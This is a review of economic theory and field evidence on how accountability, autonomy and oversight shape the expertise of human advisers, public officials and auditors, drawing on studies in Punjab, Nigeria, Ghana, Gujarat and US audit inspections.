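In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser can choose how hard to investigate but not which questions to investigate. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, suspect that the result depends on this restriction. They suggest that an adviser who disagreed with the decision-maker and could choose his questions would probably learn "not more, but rather different information" in order to be persuasive. For example, a safety adviser who expects a product to be dangerous might run the tests most likely to reveal a fault and skip those that could show that the fault rarely matters. Ilinov and colleagues don't prove this conjecture about Che and Kartik's model.

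Their own model gives a different reason to choose an adviser with another opinion. Suppose a president is 80% sure that one of two policies is right, and a minister will make the choice. A correct choice is worth 1 to each of them, and a wrong one is worth 0. Learning the truth is worth 0.2 to a minister who shares her opinion, since he expects to be right four times in five anyway. It is worth 0.5 to one who thinks the odds are even, but only 0.05 to one who is 95% sure that she is wrong. On this account, the president benefits from a minister who is unsure which policy is right, and one who confidently disagrees with her can be worse than one who agrees.

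In the model of Ilinov and colleagues, the expert chooses what kind of evidence to collect, and he looks for evidence that tells him most about the possibility he already considers likely. His opinion therefore affects the final decision as well as the amount of research. The principal does best with an expert who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. The same expert is best whether he makes the decision or only recommends one.

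Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, shows that an adviser who can choose what to learn always passes on everything he has learned. He would have little reason to go to the trouble of learning something and then hide it. A principal who checks her adviser's honesty may therefore find nothing wrong, even if his bias kept him from investigating what she most needed to know.

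Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, find that a principal's decisions can be more precise when she relies on a biased expert's advice than when she does her own research, even if he is no better at research than she is. They also find that taking his advice may often work better than letting him decide.

In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) find that ordering advisers to disclose what they learn can stop the most competent ones from learning. In their model, advisers prefer policies closer to the status quo than the leader does, and some would rather keep quiet. The leader trusts a competent adviser's evidence more and moves policy further because of it, so a competent adviser has more to lose by revealing what he knows. The order changes nothing if an adviser would share everything anyway.

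For example, suppose the best policy for the leader is on average the status quo, with a variance of 1, and the adviser wants policy to move only a fifth as far from the status quo as the leader does. If the adviser's evidence is as noisy as the leader's initial guess, forced disclosure adds 0.30 to his expected policy loss. If his evidence is four times as precise, it adds 0.48. A reward of 0.40 for providing information would therefore be enough to get the first adviser to do the research, but not the second. If disclosure were not required, the second could study the subject and report only findings that would not move policy too far. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that when advisers choose whether to acquire information, a leader should require disclosure only from relatively incompetent ones.

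### Looking competent

So far, the adviser has mainly cared about the decision. If he also cares about keeping his job or winning promotion, he will consider how his advice makes him look. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) use the term for cases in which effective accountability makes an agency less likely to serve its principal. This can happen even when nobody is foolish, because the principal doesn't know how able or well-intentioned the agency is and often can't tell whether its choice was right. She therefore rewards the choice she would expect from a good agency, which may not be the one that serves her best.

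They describe several forms of the problem. Pandering is choosing the popular policy despite believing another would be better for the principal. Posturing is taking a bold risk when the conventional choice is probably better, and persistence is keeping an earlier policy despite new evidence against it. One of their examples is a US transport secretary deciding whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. If the president expects a capable secretary to favour the cameras, the secretary might require them even after studies suggested they were not worth the expense.

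Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing what an expert does and observing the consequences. For example, an inspector might have to say whether a bridge is safe. Half of all bridges are unsafe and half of all inspectors are good, but no inspector knows whether he is good. A good inspector always recognises an unsafe bridge, but his judgement of a safe one is no better than a coin toss. A bad inspector's judgement is no better than a coin toss on any bridge.

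Suppose the principal sees the inspector's verdict and later learns the truth. If he called an unsafe bridge safe, she knows he is bad. If he correctly called it unsafe, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance he is good. If the bridge was safe, she learns nothing about him from either verdict. Calling a bridge unsafe therefore never harms his reputation, so he does it every time, whatever his inspection suggests. He is right half the time, and the principal learns nothing about his ability.

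If the principal could see only whether the inspector was right, a correct verdict would raise her estimate of the chance that he is good to 60%, and a wrong one would lower it to 40%. He would then follow his evidence and be right five times in eight. She would get better decisions and could more easily tell good inspectors from bad ones.

The problem arises when one verdict makes an expert look much better than the other. If good inspectors were also right about at least three-quarters of safe bridges, an inspector whose principal saw his verdicts would still report honestly. The problem gets worse when results are hard to observe, because fear of being wrong discourages experts from conforming. Prat therefore expects institutions to keep a decision private until its consequences are visible. He points out that Sweden's strong freedom of information law lets citizens see information about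 a public decision only after the government has implemented it.

Prat also cites a 1992 comparison that found US pension funds earned less than mutual funds. Pension fund managers discuss strategy with professional investors, while mutual fund investors mostly look at annual returns. The pension funds' lower returns fit his model, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways. Advice is also harder to hide than investment decisions, because the principal has to hear a recommendation before she can use it. At most, an organisation could keep the advice from whoever decides the adviser's promotion.

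Prat attributes the harm in his model to experts ignoring what they know, not to their making less effort. The inspector is given his evidence. If he had to work for it, but planned to call every bridge unsafe anyway, he would have no career reason to do the work. Experts who expect to ignore evidence might therefore gather less of it, but that is an inference from Prat's model.

An unreliable recommendation is weak evidence that the adviser did not do the research. In Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), *Pandering to Persuade*, the adviser already knows how good each project is but worries that the principal will reject them all. He therefore leans towards projects that look better to her, even when both of them would prefer another. This makes his advice worse without changing what he knows. Che and Kartik's dissenting adviser also gives less complete advice, yet he learns more than one who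 agrees with the principal.

Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* does include the official's decision whether to learn. The official chooses between the status quo, a moderate reform and a radical reform. Some officials want whatever is best for the principal, while others always prefer the status quo. The principal sees the choice but must decide whether to keep the official before she knows how it turned out. She associates the status quo with officials who don't share her aims, so an official who wants to keep his job avoids it even when it is the right choice.

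Career worries can keep an official from learning which policy is right. Suppose the status quo, the moderate reform and the radical reform sit at 0, 1 and 3, and are right with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right policy. An uninformed official chooses the moderate reform. If he had no career worries, learning would save him 1 when the status quo was right and 4 when the radical reform was right, so it would be worth 1.25 on average. If he would never dare to choose the status quo, learning helps only when the radical reform is right, and is worth 1 on average. If research costs 1.2, an official without career worries would therefore learn, but one with them stays uninformed.

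Liu proposes removing the status quo as an option. The moderate reform then becomes the suspiciously cautious choice, and the principal can credibly dismiss anyone who makes it. The official can no longer stay both safe and uninformed. If keeping his job is worth 2 to him, learning is now worth 1.5, because in a quarter of cases he learns that the radical reform is right and can keep his job by choosing it. The remedy may not work, because the model also allows an outcome in which everyone still chooses the moderate reform, nobody learns and nobody loses his job.

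Szalay's principal removes options to make ignorance riskier, whereas Liu's restriction changes which choices look bad. Liu suggests that China's pilot reform programmes may have worked this way, because they required local officials to try something new, but presents this as an application, not a test. Liu's official also makes the decision himself, so extending the result to an adviser whom the principal judges by his recommendations is an inference. In the model, the principal can't see whether the official did any research. If she could, doing research would itself be some evidence that he shared her aims.

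### Experiments on having to explain oneself

Psychologists have studied accountability by telling people that they will have to justify their judgements to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, increases it or makes no difference. People think more carefully and self-critically if they don't know what their audience believes and expect it to judge how they reached their conclusion. It also helps if they learn before forming an opinion that they will be accountable. If they know what the audience thinks, they can adopt its view, which takes much less thought.

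This seems to conflict with Che and Kartik's model, where knowing the principal's opinion makes the adviser work harder. The reason may be that their adviser cares about the decision, while participants in an experiment often have little at stake except the audience's approval. If so, knowing the principal's opinion would motivate advisers who care about the outcome but lead those who mainly want to please the principal to think less.

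Canice Prendergast's older economic model of "yes men", which Prat summarises, describes the second kind of adviser. He works to learn something and also has a rough idea of what the principal has learned for herself. If his pay depends on his report, he shifts the report towards her view. She can make him honest by paying him the same whatever he says, but then he makes as little effort as possible, so she may have to choose between effort and honesty.

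Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) tested account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The task was close to their normal work, but the result concerns which information they used, not how much they gathered.

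Later work has complicated the advice to judge people on their reasoning rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) examines this distinction. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with over a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right, and Prat would expect accountability for results to work well under that condition. If an adviser assesses a chemical that may cause cancer in thirty years, the results of the advice probably won't be known until after the adviser has retired.

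## Field studies of public officials in Pakistan and Nigeria

A procurement officer's results are easier to judge than a cancer-risk adviser's, because anyone can compare what two offices paid for the same printer paper. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, a randomised experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. Officers who received more authority over their purchases paid lower prices. Studies of civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana also link autonomy to better performance. These studies measured prices and completed work rather than what officials knew. Their results are consistent with the theory that autonomy encourages learning, but they don't show that learning caused the better results.

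### Buying supplies in Punjab

Procurement officers in Punjab buy everyday supplies for government offices. Before the government pays for a purchase, the Accountant General's office checks the paperwork and can ask for more documents or delay approval. Here the officer is the agency, the provincial government is the principal, and the monitor in the Accountant General's office is the overseer.

Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 officers in 26 districts to four groups. The first group received more autonomy. These officers had cash they could spend without prior approval, and for other purchases monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The second group kept the old rules but could earn performance pay, with a bonus of up to two months' salary for officers who ranked highest on value for money. The third group received both changes, and the fourth received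 neither.

An officer might pay less by buying worse goods. The researchers therefore concentrated on standard items, such as paper and pens, and recorded their features in enough detail to compare prices for equivalent goods.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9% without reducing quality. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true saving could plausibly be several percentage points higher or lower. Performance pay alone had a small average effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Officers who received both did about as well as those who received only autonomy.

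Random assignment makes the Punjab experiment stronger evidence than the reorganisation of the Argentine bank, where loan officers gained authority as part of a wider change. Officers with and without autonomy were alike on average beforehand, so the new rules very probably caused the lower prices. But the autonomy group received both the cash and the fixed list of documents, so the 9% is their combined effect.

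### Why the monitor mattered

Some monitors approved purchases throughout the year, while others tended to leave approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Giving officers autonomy reduced prices more when their monitors tended to delay approvals. Performance pay reduced prices only for officers whose monitors approved purchases throughout the year.

Bandiera and colleagues attribute both results to who controls the price. If a monitor's delays make purchases expensive, taking power away from him helps, but paying the officer a bonus does not, because the officer can do little about the delays. If the monitor causes few delays, taking power away from him helps less, and the officer has enough control over the price for a bonus to work.

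The value of information can produce the same pattern. Suppose buying from a cheaper shop is worth 4 to an officer because it leaves money for other supplies, and a bonus would add 2. He benefits only if the monitor allows the purchase, and otherwise has to go back to his usual supplier. The table shows the value to him of finding out where the cheaper shop is.

| | Monitor lets 90% through | Monitor lets 30% through |
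|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Bonus only | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Autonomy only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Autonomy adds 2.8 under the obstructive monitor and only 0.4 under the helpful one, while the bonus adds 0.6 under the obstructive monitor and 1.8 under the helpful one. The illustration also implies that officers with both autonomy and a bonus should search hardest, but in Punjab they did no better than officers with autonomy alone.

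A monitor who checks paperwork is more like a court that can block an agency's rule than like Aghion and Tirole's manager, because he does not look for the cheapest shop himself. In Stephenson's model, the effect of such checks on research depends on which option they make harder to choose. If an officer's usual supplier already has the right papers and a new one does not, the checks mostly discourage him from trying the new one, so he has less reason to find out what it charges. Bandiera and colleagues did not test this model in Punjab, so applying it there is an inference.

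The officers were still accountable, because auditors could examine purchases afterwards. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. An officer who expects such an audit can still act on what he has learned about prices, and he may have more reason to learn if the auditor checks value for money rather than only whether receipts are missing.

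According to the same summary, greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to procurement jobs. The experiment tested officers who were already in their posts, so it provides little evidence about who would apply if the rules were permanently looser.

### Finished projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied about 4,700 projects run by organisations in the Nigerian civil service. According to the International Growth Centre's *Managing Bureaucrats*, most involved construction, such as roads, buildings and small dams, and independent teams that included engineers assessed how much of each was complete. These assessments are more reliable than a ministry's rating of its own performance.

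Rasul and Rogger measured management by surveying the organisations responsible for the projects, adapting a method economists had developed for private firms. Interviewers asked about everyday practices and scored the answers. The autonomy score reflected, among other things, how much staff contributed to policy and how flexibly they could respond to local needs. A separate score for incentives and monitoring reflected how the organisation tracked performance and rewarded good work.

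Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with stronger incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In Rasul and Rogger's 2013 working paper on the same data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the autonomy score (roughly the typical difference between an organisation and the average) went with an 18% higher completion rate. The same increase in the incentives and monitoring score went with a 14% lower rate.

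Nobody assigned these practices at random, so the figures are correlations. Rasul and Rogger could compare similar projects run by different organisations, which makes it less likely that differences in performance arose because some organisations had easier work. But they could not rule out that poor performance leads to monitoring. Suppose weak organisations finish 40% of their projects without monitoring and 50% with it, while strong ones finish 70% without it. If the government monitors only the weak ones, a survey will show that monitored organisations finish 50% and the others 70%. Monitoring would then look harmful even though it had raised the weak organisations' completion rate by ten percentage points.

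A similar problem affects autonomy. As with the government agencies in Bawn's work, superiors may leave an office alone because it is already competent.

The monitoring score also combines arrangements that are separate in the models. A bonus for finishing a road on time should affect learning differently from a monthly form, and a single score can't show which of the two is associated with unfinished roads. The 2013 working paper attributes the negative association partly to badly targeted incentives for staff with several tasks at once. Such staff may concentrate on whatever their superiors measure, like an agency that does more of the work a court can see and less of the rest. In *Managing bureaucracy to improve public service delivery*, the International Growth Centre says the project also examined how the effects of autonomy vary between projects and organisations, following Aghion and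 Tirole. This connects the study to the theory, but even if the effects varied as the theory predicts, that would not show whether officials had learned more.

Rogger and Rasul later did a similar study in Ghana with Martin Williams, *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (2018), using a survey of civil servants in 45 organisations and administrative records of over 3,600 tasks. They again found that output was higher where staff had more autonomy and lower where incentives and monitoring were stronger. Each result compares organisations with similar scores on the other measure. The records cover many tasks, but the comparison of management practices is between only 45 organisations.

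The Ghanaian result makes it less likely that the Nigerian result was specific to that country or to construction work. It is much weaker evidence about causation, because two of the same researchers used a similar method and Ghana's government, like Nigeria's, may monitor its weakest offices most closely.

The published version, *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, also considers how clear each task was. Monitoring was associated with lower completion mainly for tasks that were hard to specify in advance, and autonomy with higher completion mainly where it was hard to tell afterwards whether staff had finished. This fits the theory fairly well, because an official has more to find out when her task can't be spelled out at the start. But the results would also fit if monitors simply got in the way more often on unclear tasks. Rasul and colleagues conclude only that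 stronger incentives and monitoring may backfire in some organisations.

### Explanations that do not involve learning

Bypassing a slow monitor could reduce prices even if the officer learned nothing. Suppose a box of paper costs 100 rupees from a supplier who expects prompt payment and 110 from one who expects to wait until the end of the fiscal year. If autonomy removes the delay, the price falls from 110 to 100, or about 9%. Suppose instead that there is no delay, but half the local shops charge 120 and half charge 100. An officer who picks a shop at random pays 110 on average, and one who checks every shop's price pays 100. The average saving is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the officer had learned anything.

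The results for different monitors also don't show whether delay itself was the problem or monitors' obstruction had discouraged officers from learning. Autonomy would help most under slow monitors if delay were the problem, because there would be more of it to remove, but the same pattern would appear if obstruction had discouraged learning.

Bribery could also explain why prices fell. A monitor who can hold up an approval may demand money to release it, and the supplier can recover the bribe by charging the office more. Taking away the monitor's power would then reduce the price without anyone searching for a better one. If the officers had used their new freedom mainly to take bribes or favour their friends, prices should have risen. They fell, so on average the old approvals seem to have added more to prices than they saved by preventing abuse. Some officers may still have abused their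 freedom, and we can't tell from the lower prices whether the monitors had been corrupt or merely slow.

Autonomy may also improve morale. The Blavatnik School of Government's *A balancing act of management approaches* interprets the Ghanaian findings as a possible sign that autonomy is motivating in itself. An official who feels trusted might turn up on time and answer letters faster without learning anything new. She might also study her subject harder, so autonomy could increase expertise partly by improving morale. Her reason for learning would still differ from the one in the models, where she learns because she expects to use the knowledge.

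Delay seems particularly plausible for Nigeria. Rasul and Rogger's working paper reports that 38% of the projects never started. Some may have stalled because officials didn't know enough to plan them, but even a ministry that knows how to build a dam can't begin if the money doesn't arrive. Autonomy might help officials deal with such obstacles without making them more expert.

### How to measure expertise directly

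A researcher could repeat the Punjab experiment and test what officers know about prices. Shortly before a purchase, she could ask each officer what nearby shops charge for an item and pay for accurate answers, while assistants posing as ordinary customers record the actual prices in the same shops. She would need to ask the same questions before introducing autonomy and record how many quotes each officer obtained.

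The explanations would then lead to different results:

| Explanation for lower prices | What the same shop charges the office | What the officer knows about prices |
|---|---|---|
| Less delay | Falls | No change |
| Fewer bribes to monitors | Falls | No change |
| More learning | May fall if he uses what he knows to bargain | Improves |
| Better morale | May fall if he bargains harder | May improve |

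Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the researcher would want to know how much of the saving each one explains. To isolate delay, the researcher could give monitors in some districts a strict deadline but let them keep the power to refuse. If the deadline alone produced most of the saving and officers knew no more about prices than before, faster approval would be the likely explanation. If officers learned more only when monitors also lost the power to refuse, that would support the claim that being blocked discourages learning.

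Separating the incentive to learn from better morale would be harder, since both could improve an officer's knowledge. The researcher could give each officer authority over a randomly chosen subset of goods. One officer might be free to buy stationery but need approval for cleaning supplies, and another the reverse. If officers learn because they expect to use the knowledge, the first should learn more about stationery and the second more about cleaning supplies. Better morale alone should make each learn about both.

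This design would combine the random assignment of the Punjab experiment with a measure of learning. Richardson tried to measure learning by surveying US federal executives about training and outside advice. The design would work best for knowledge that a researcher can check against a known answer, such as the price of paper. Testing whether a ministry's engineers understand a river well enough to dam it would require other engineers who had studied the same river.

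## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and financial auditors in the United States

An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that used such checks and changed whom environmental auditors answered to. The United States had made a more limited change in 2002. Companies still chose and paid their financial auditors, but a new public body began to inspect the auditors' work.

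Audits improved on most measures in both places, which we would not expect if accountability always discouraged learning. This is largely because these auditors were already accountable to the companies they audited.

### Auditors who depended on the polluter

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A third-party auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator was the principal and the auditor was the agency, but the plant chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and decided whether to rehire the auditor.

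Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

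The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace him.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not where they would happen.
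- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a mixture of fine dust and droplets, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

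The new system reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of readings in the repeat checks fell there.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because of lower water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants reduces this gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. That fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits might have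 had little effect on pollution if the regulator had been unwilling to punish the worst polluters.

### Did the auditors learn more?

The experiment measured accuracy, which depends on both honesty and effort. An auditor who reports 140 when the true figure is 300 may have measured 300 and lied, or he may have measured nothing. The low fees suggest that skipping the measurement was common. If so, the new system also increased expertise, because more auditors found out what a plant was emitting. Duflo and colleagues could not tell how often each kind of false report occurred.

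Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. Better training or recruitment therefore can't explain much of the result. The firms followed standard procedures and already had the skill to take a reading, but the new system changed their incentive to take it and report it.

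To see why, suppose a plant has an even chance of exceeding the limit, and an auditor who reports that it does loses the plant's business, which is worth 10 to him. The regulator repeats one reading in five and penalises any wrong report it discovers. The table shows how much the auditor gains by measuring before he reports.

| Penalty for a wrong report | Plant can drop the auditor | Regulator assigns the auditor |
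|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 | 1 | 6 |

With no penalty, even an assigned auditor can take his fee and make up the numbers. With a penalty of 40, an auditor who depends on the plant would pass it even if he knew it was over the limit, since a one-in-five chance of losing 40 is better than a certain loss of 10. He has no reason to take a reading, because it couldn't change his report. An assigned auditor has no business to lose, and measuring saves him the average loss of 4 from guessing. With a penalty of 60, the dependent auditor would report a violation if he found one, but he gains little from looking because finding one would lose him the client.

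Answering to a client and answering to a public overseer can therefore have opposite effects on what an auditor learns, although both can remove or punish the auditor. The reform in Gujarat both took that power away from the client and strengthened the overseer. The study was too small to test each part of the reform separately, and Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another, as they do in the table.

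The evidence on some parts of the new system is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after allowing for existing trends. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the gap between the highest and lowest fees was only 17,500. An auditor who thought only about that year's fee could still have made more money by inventing readings, so the fear of losing future work or certification probably mattered too. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system once the surprise checks had reached them. A public overseer may therefore be able to improve audits even when clients still choose the auditor.

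Two years may be too short to show whether such a system keeps working, since auditors could eventually start colluding with the people who check them. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also allow random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), but they do not address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

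### A public inspector for financial auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Board is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. It inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Companies still hire, pay and dismiss their auditors, so American auditors answer to both a client and a public overseer.

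Inspectors give a firm advance notice of their visit and ask for details of its audits and the people who did them (Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019)). They then select audits, favouring those with a higher risk of error, read the files and interview the teams. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), a summary of research by Daniel Aobdia, the Board publishes serious faults in individual audits without naming the client, though the client usually finds out. It publishes criticisms of a firm's general practices only if the firm fails to correct them within a year.

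The inspectors judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence for his opinion. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's informed principal, they do not study the company's accounts afresh and replace his opinion with their own. An inspector is therefore unlikely to make an auditor's work redundant by finding the answer first, which removes one of the main reasons to expect oversight to discourage learning. This is an inference from how inspections work, and nobody has tested it directly.

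*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine US auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts, divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Across the nine regimes, governments did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The study did not measure how well the audits worked.

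### What auditors did after inspections

Every auditor of an American listed company is subject to inspection, so researchers have had trouble finding a comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found one among the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors are also subject to inspection by the Board, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

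Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, than auditors in countries that kept inspectors out. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are serious faults in a company's checks on its own accounts. Their clients did less earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier. The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection was the cause. Still, the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results only after inspections began.

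*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox 2015, a working paper published as an article in 2017) compares what inspectors wrote about different audit firms in the United States. Auditors must give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness in a client's internal controls. The number of adverse opinions fell in the late 2000s, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. DeFond and Lennox cite a study in which only 32% of companies that had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time of the error. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on internal control audits.

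Audit firms that received harsher criticism later gave more adverse opinions. A client's predicted chance of getting one was 2.0% if its auditor's deficiency rate was at the 10th percentile and 5.2% if it was at the 90th. The additional adverse opinions tended to go to clients whose accounts were in fact materially wrong, which suggests that the auditors had not merely become more cautious. Fees also rose at the firms that the Board inspected every year, as one would expect if they were doing more work. Fees did not rise significantly at the smaller firms, perhaps because those firms' clients were unwilling to pay for better audits.

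While working at the Board, Aobdia had access to confidential records, including the hours that the eight largest firms spent on each audit. After inspectors found a serious fault in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year than on clients whose audits had not been inspected, and partners spent 20% more. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to restate their accounts. Hours also rose on other audits at the same office or under the same partner.

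A clean inspection had the opposite effect. Audit quality fell the next year, and hours fell a year after that. Aobdia suggests that auditors relaxed because the Board was less likely to inspect the same audit again soon, or because they concluded they had been doing more than necessary. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients had hired them for better work. Other auditors' clients may barely notice additional effort, so those auditors aim for the inspector's standard.

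About 72% of inspected audits passed. If the Board inspected 50 of a large firm's 1,000 audits, about 36 would pass and 14 would have findings, so inspection would directly reduce effort on more audits than it would increase it. Aobdia believes that the net effect is positive and points out that inspections reach few audits. But this also limits the direct gains, so the overall benefit must come largely from the threat of inspection and from improvements on other audits. Chance may also exaggerate both the increases and the decreases in effort, since unusually poor or good audits tend to be followed by more typical ones.

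Aobdia recommends making inspections less predictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality*, a study of audit firms' checks on their own staff, shows why this might help. It found that teams could often predict which audits their firm would check and concentrated their effort on those. After a favourable rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort.

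### Paperwork and judgement

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews collected from auditors between 2012 and 2017. The auditors thought inspection had improved audits, but also described excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left less room for critical thinking. Some believed that being a good auditor now came at the expense of being a good accountant, because firms put more emphasis on process and less on technical accounting.

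This resembles the shift towards visible work in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model. If the complaint is right, an auditor might learn to pass inspections while becoming worse at spotting an implausible figure. But the complaint comes from people under inspection, who have an obvious reason to dislike it. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who thought their influence was broader, extending from documentation to the removal of partners. Some, however, believed auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about improving audits.

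The studies of behaviour give some reason to think that firms did more than improve their paperwork. DeFond and Lennox point out that auditors found more weaknesses, which should not have happened if they had only kept better records of tests they were already doing. Aobdia argues similarly that partners would not have needed to work more hours if firms were only tidying their files, because junior staff could have done that. Neither result rules out the loss that worries Westermann's auditors. An auditor may test internal controls more thoroughly because inspectors look at those tests, and still spend less time on the difficult accounting questions that inspectors seldom raise.

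### Experienced staff who leave

Losing experienced auditors seems to harm audits. *Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the LinkedIn résumés of 200,708 auditors to measure turnover at offices of the Big Four, the largest audit firms. Clients of offices with higher turnover were more likely to misstate their accounts. The link was stronger when the departing auditors were more experienced and skilled, and when the office had less expertise in the client's industry. University at Buffalo's *When auditors walk, clients pay* (2025) describes another study that links turnover to worse audits.

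CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024) summarises a Board study of six firms that also connects experience with quality. The firms where the most respondents had begun their careers had the lowest deficiency rates. Six firms are too few to show that long service was the reason, and a well-run firm may both keep its staff and do better audits.

It is much less clear whether inspection drives these people away. Some auditors questioned by Westermann and colleagues thought the stress would make it harder to attract and keep talent, but low starting salaries and better jobs elsewhere could have the same effect. The turnover studies compare audits at offices that lost more people with audits at offices that lost fewer, so they don't show whether inspection increases departures.

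The figures are clearer for enforcement, in which regulators punish individuals for misconduct. Fox School of Business (2026) describes a study of 465 auditors whom the SEC or the Board found responsible for misconduct between 2003 and 2019. Depending on the group, between 38% and 73% left their firm within a year. Their firms presumably lost some expertise, but the regulator may have intended to remove people who did bad audits. To measure the effect on expertise, researchers would need to follow auditors who had done nothing wrong and record whether harsh inspections made them leave, take less training or avoid complicated clients.

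### General skill and knowledge of one client

Some of what a financial auditor knows is useful on any audit, such as the accounting standards and how to test a company's controls. Other knowledge is relationship-specific, such as how one client records its warehouse stock or which of its managers is usually optimistic about sales.

Inspection seems to improve auditors' work for clients whose audits were not inspected. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries. The companies had no US listing, but their auditors were registered with the Board. Audits of these companies improved after the Board first inspected their auditors. Better methods, greater care or more staff time could explain this, but learning more about an inspected client could not. Similarly, Aobdia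 found that hours rose on other audits by the same partner.

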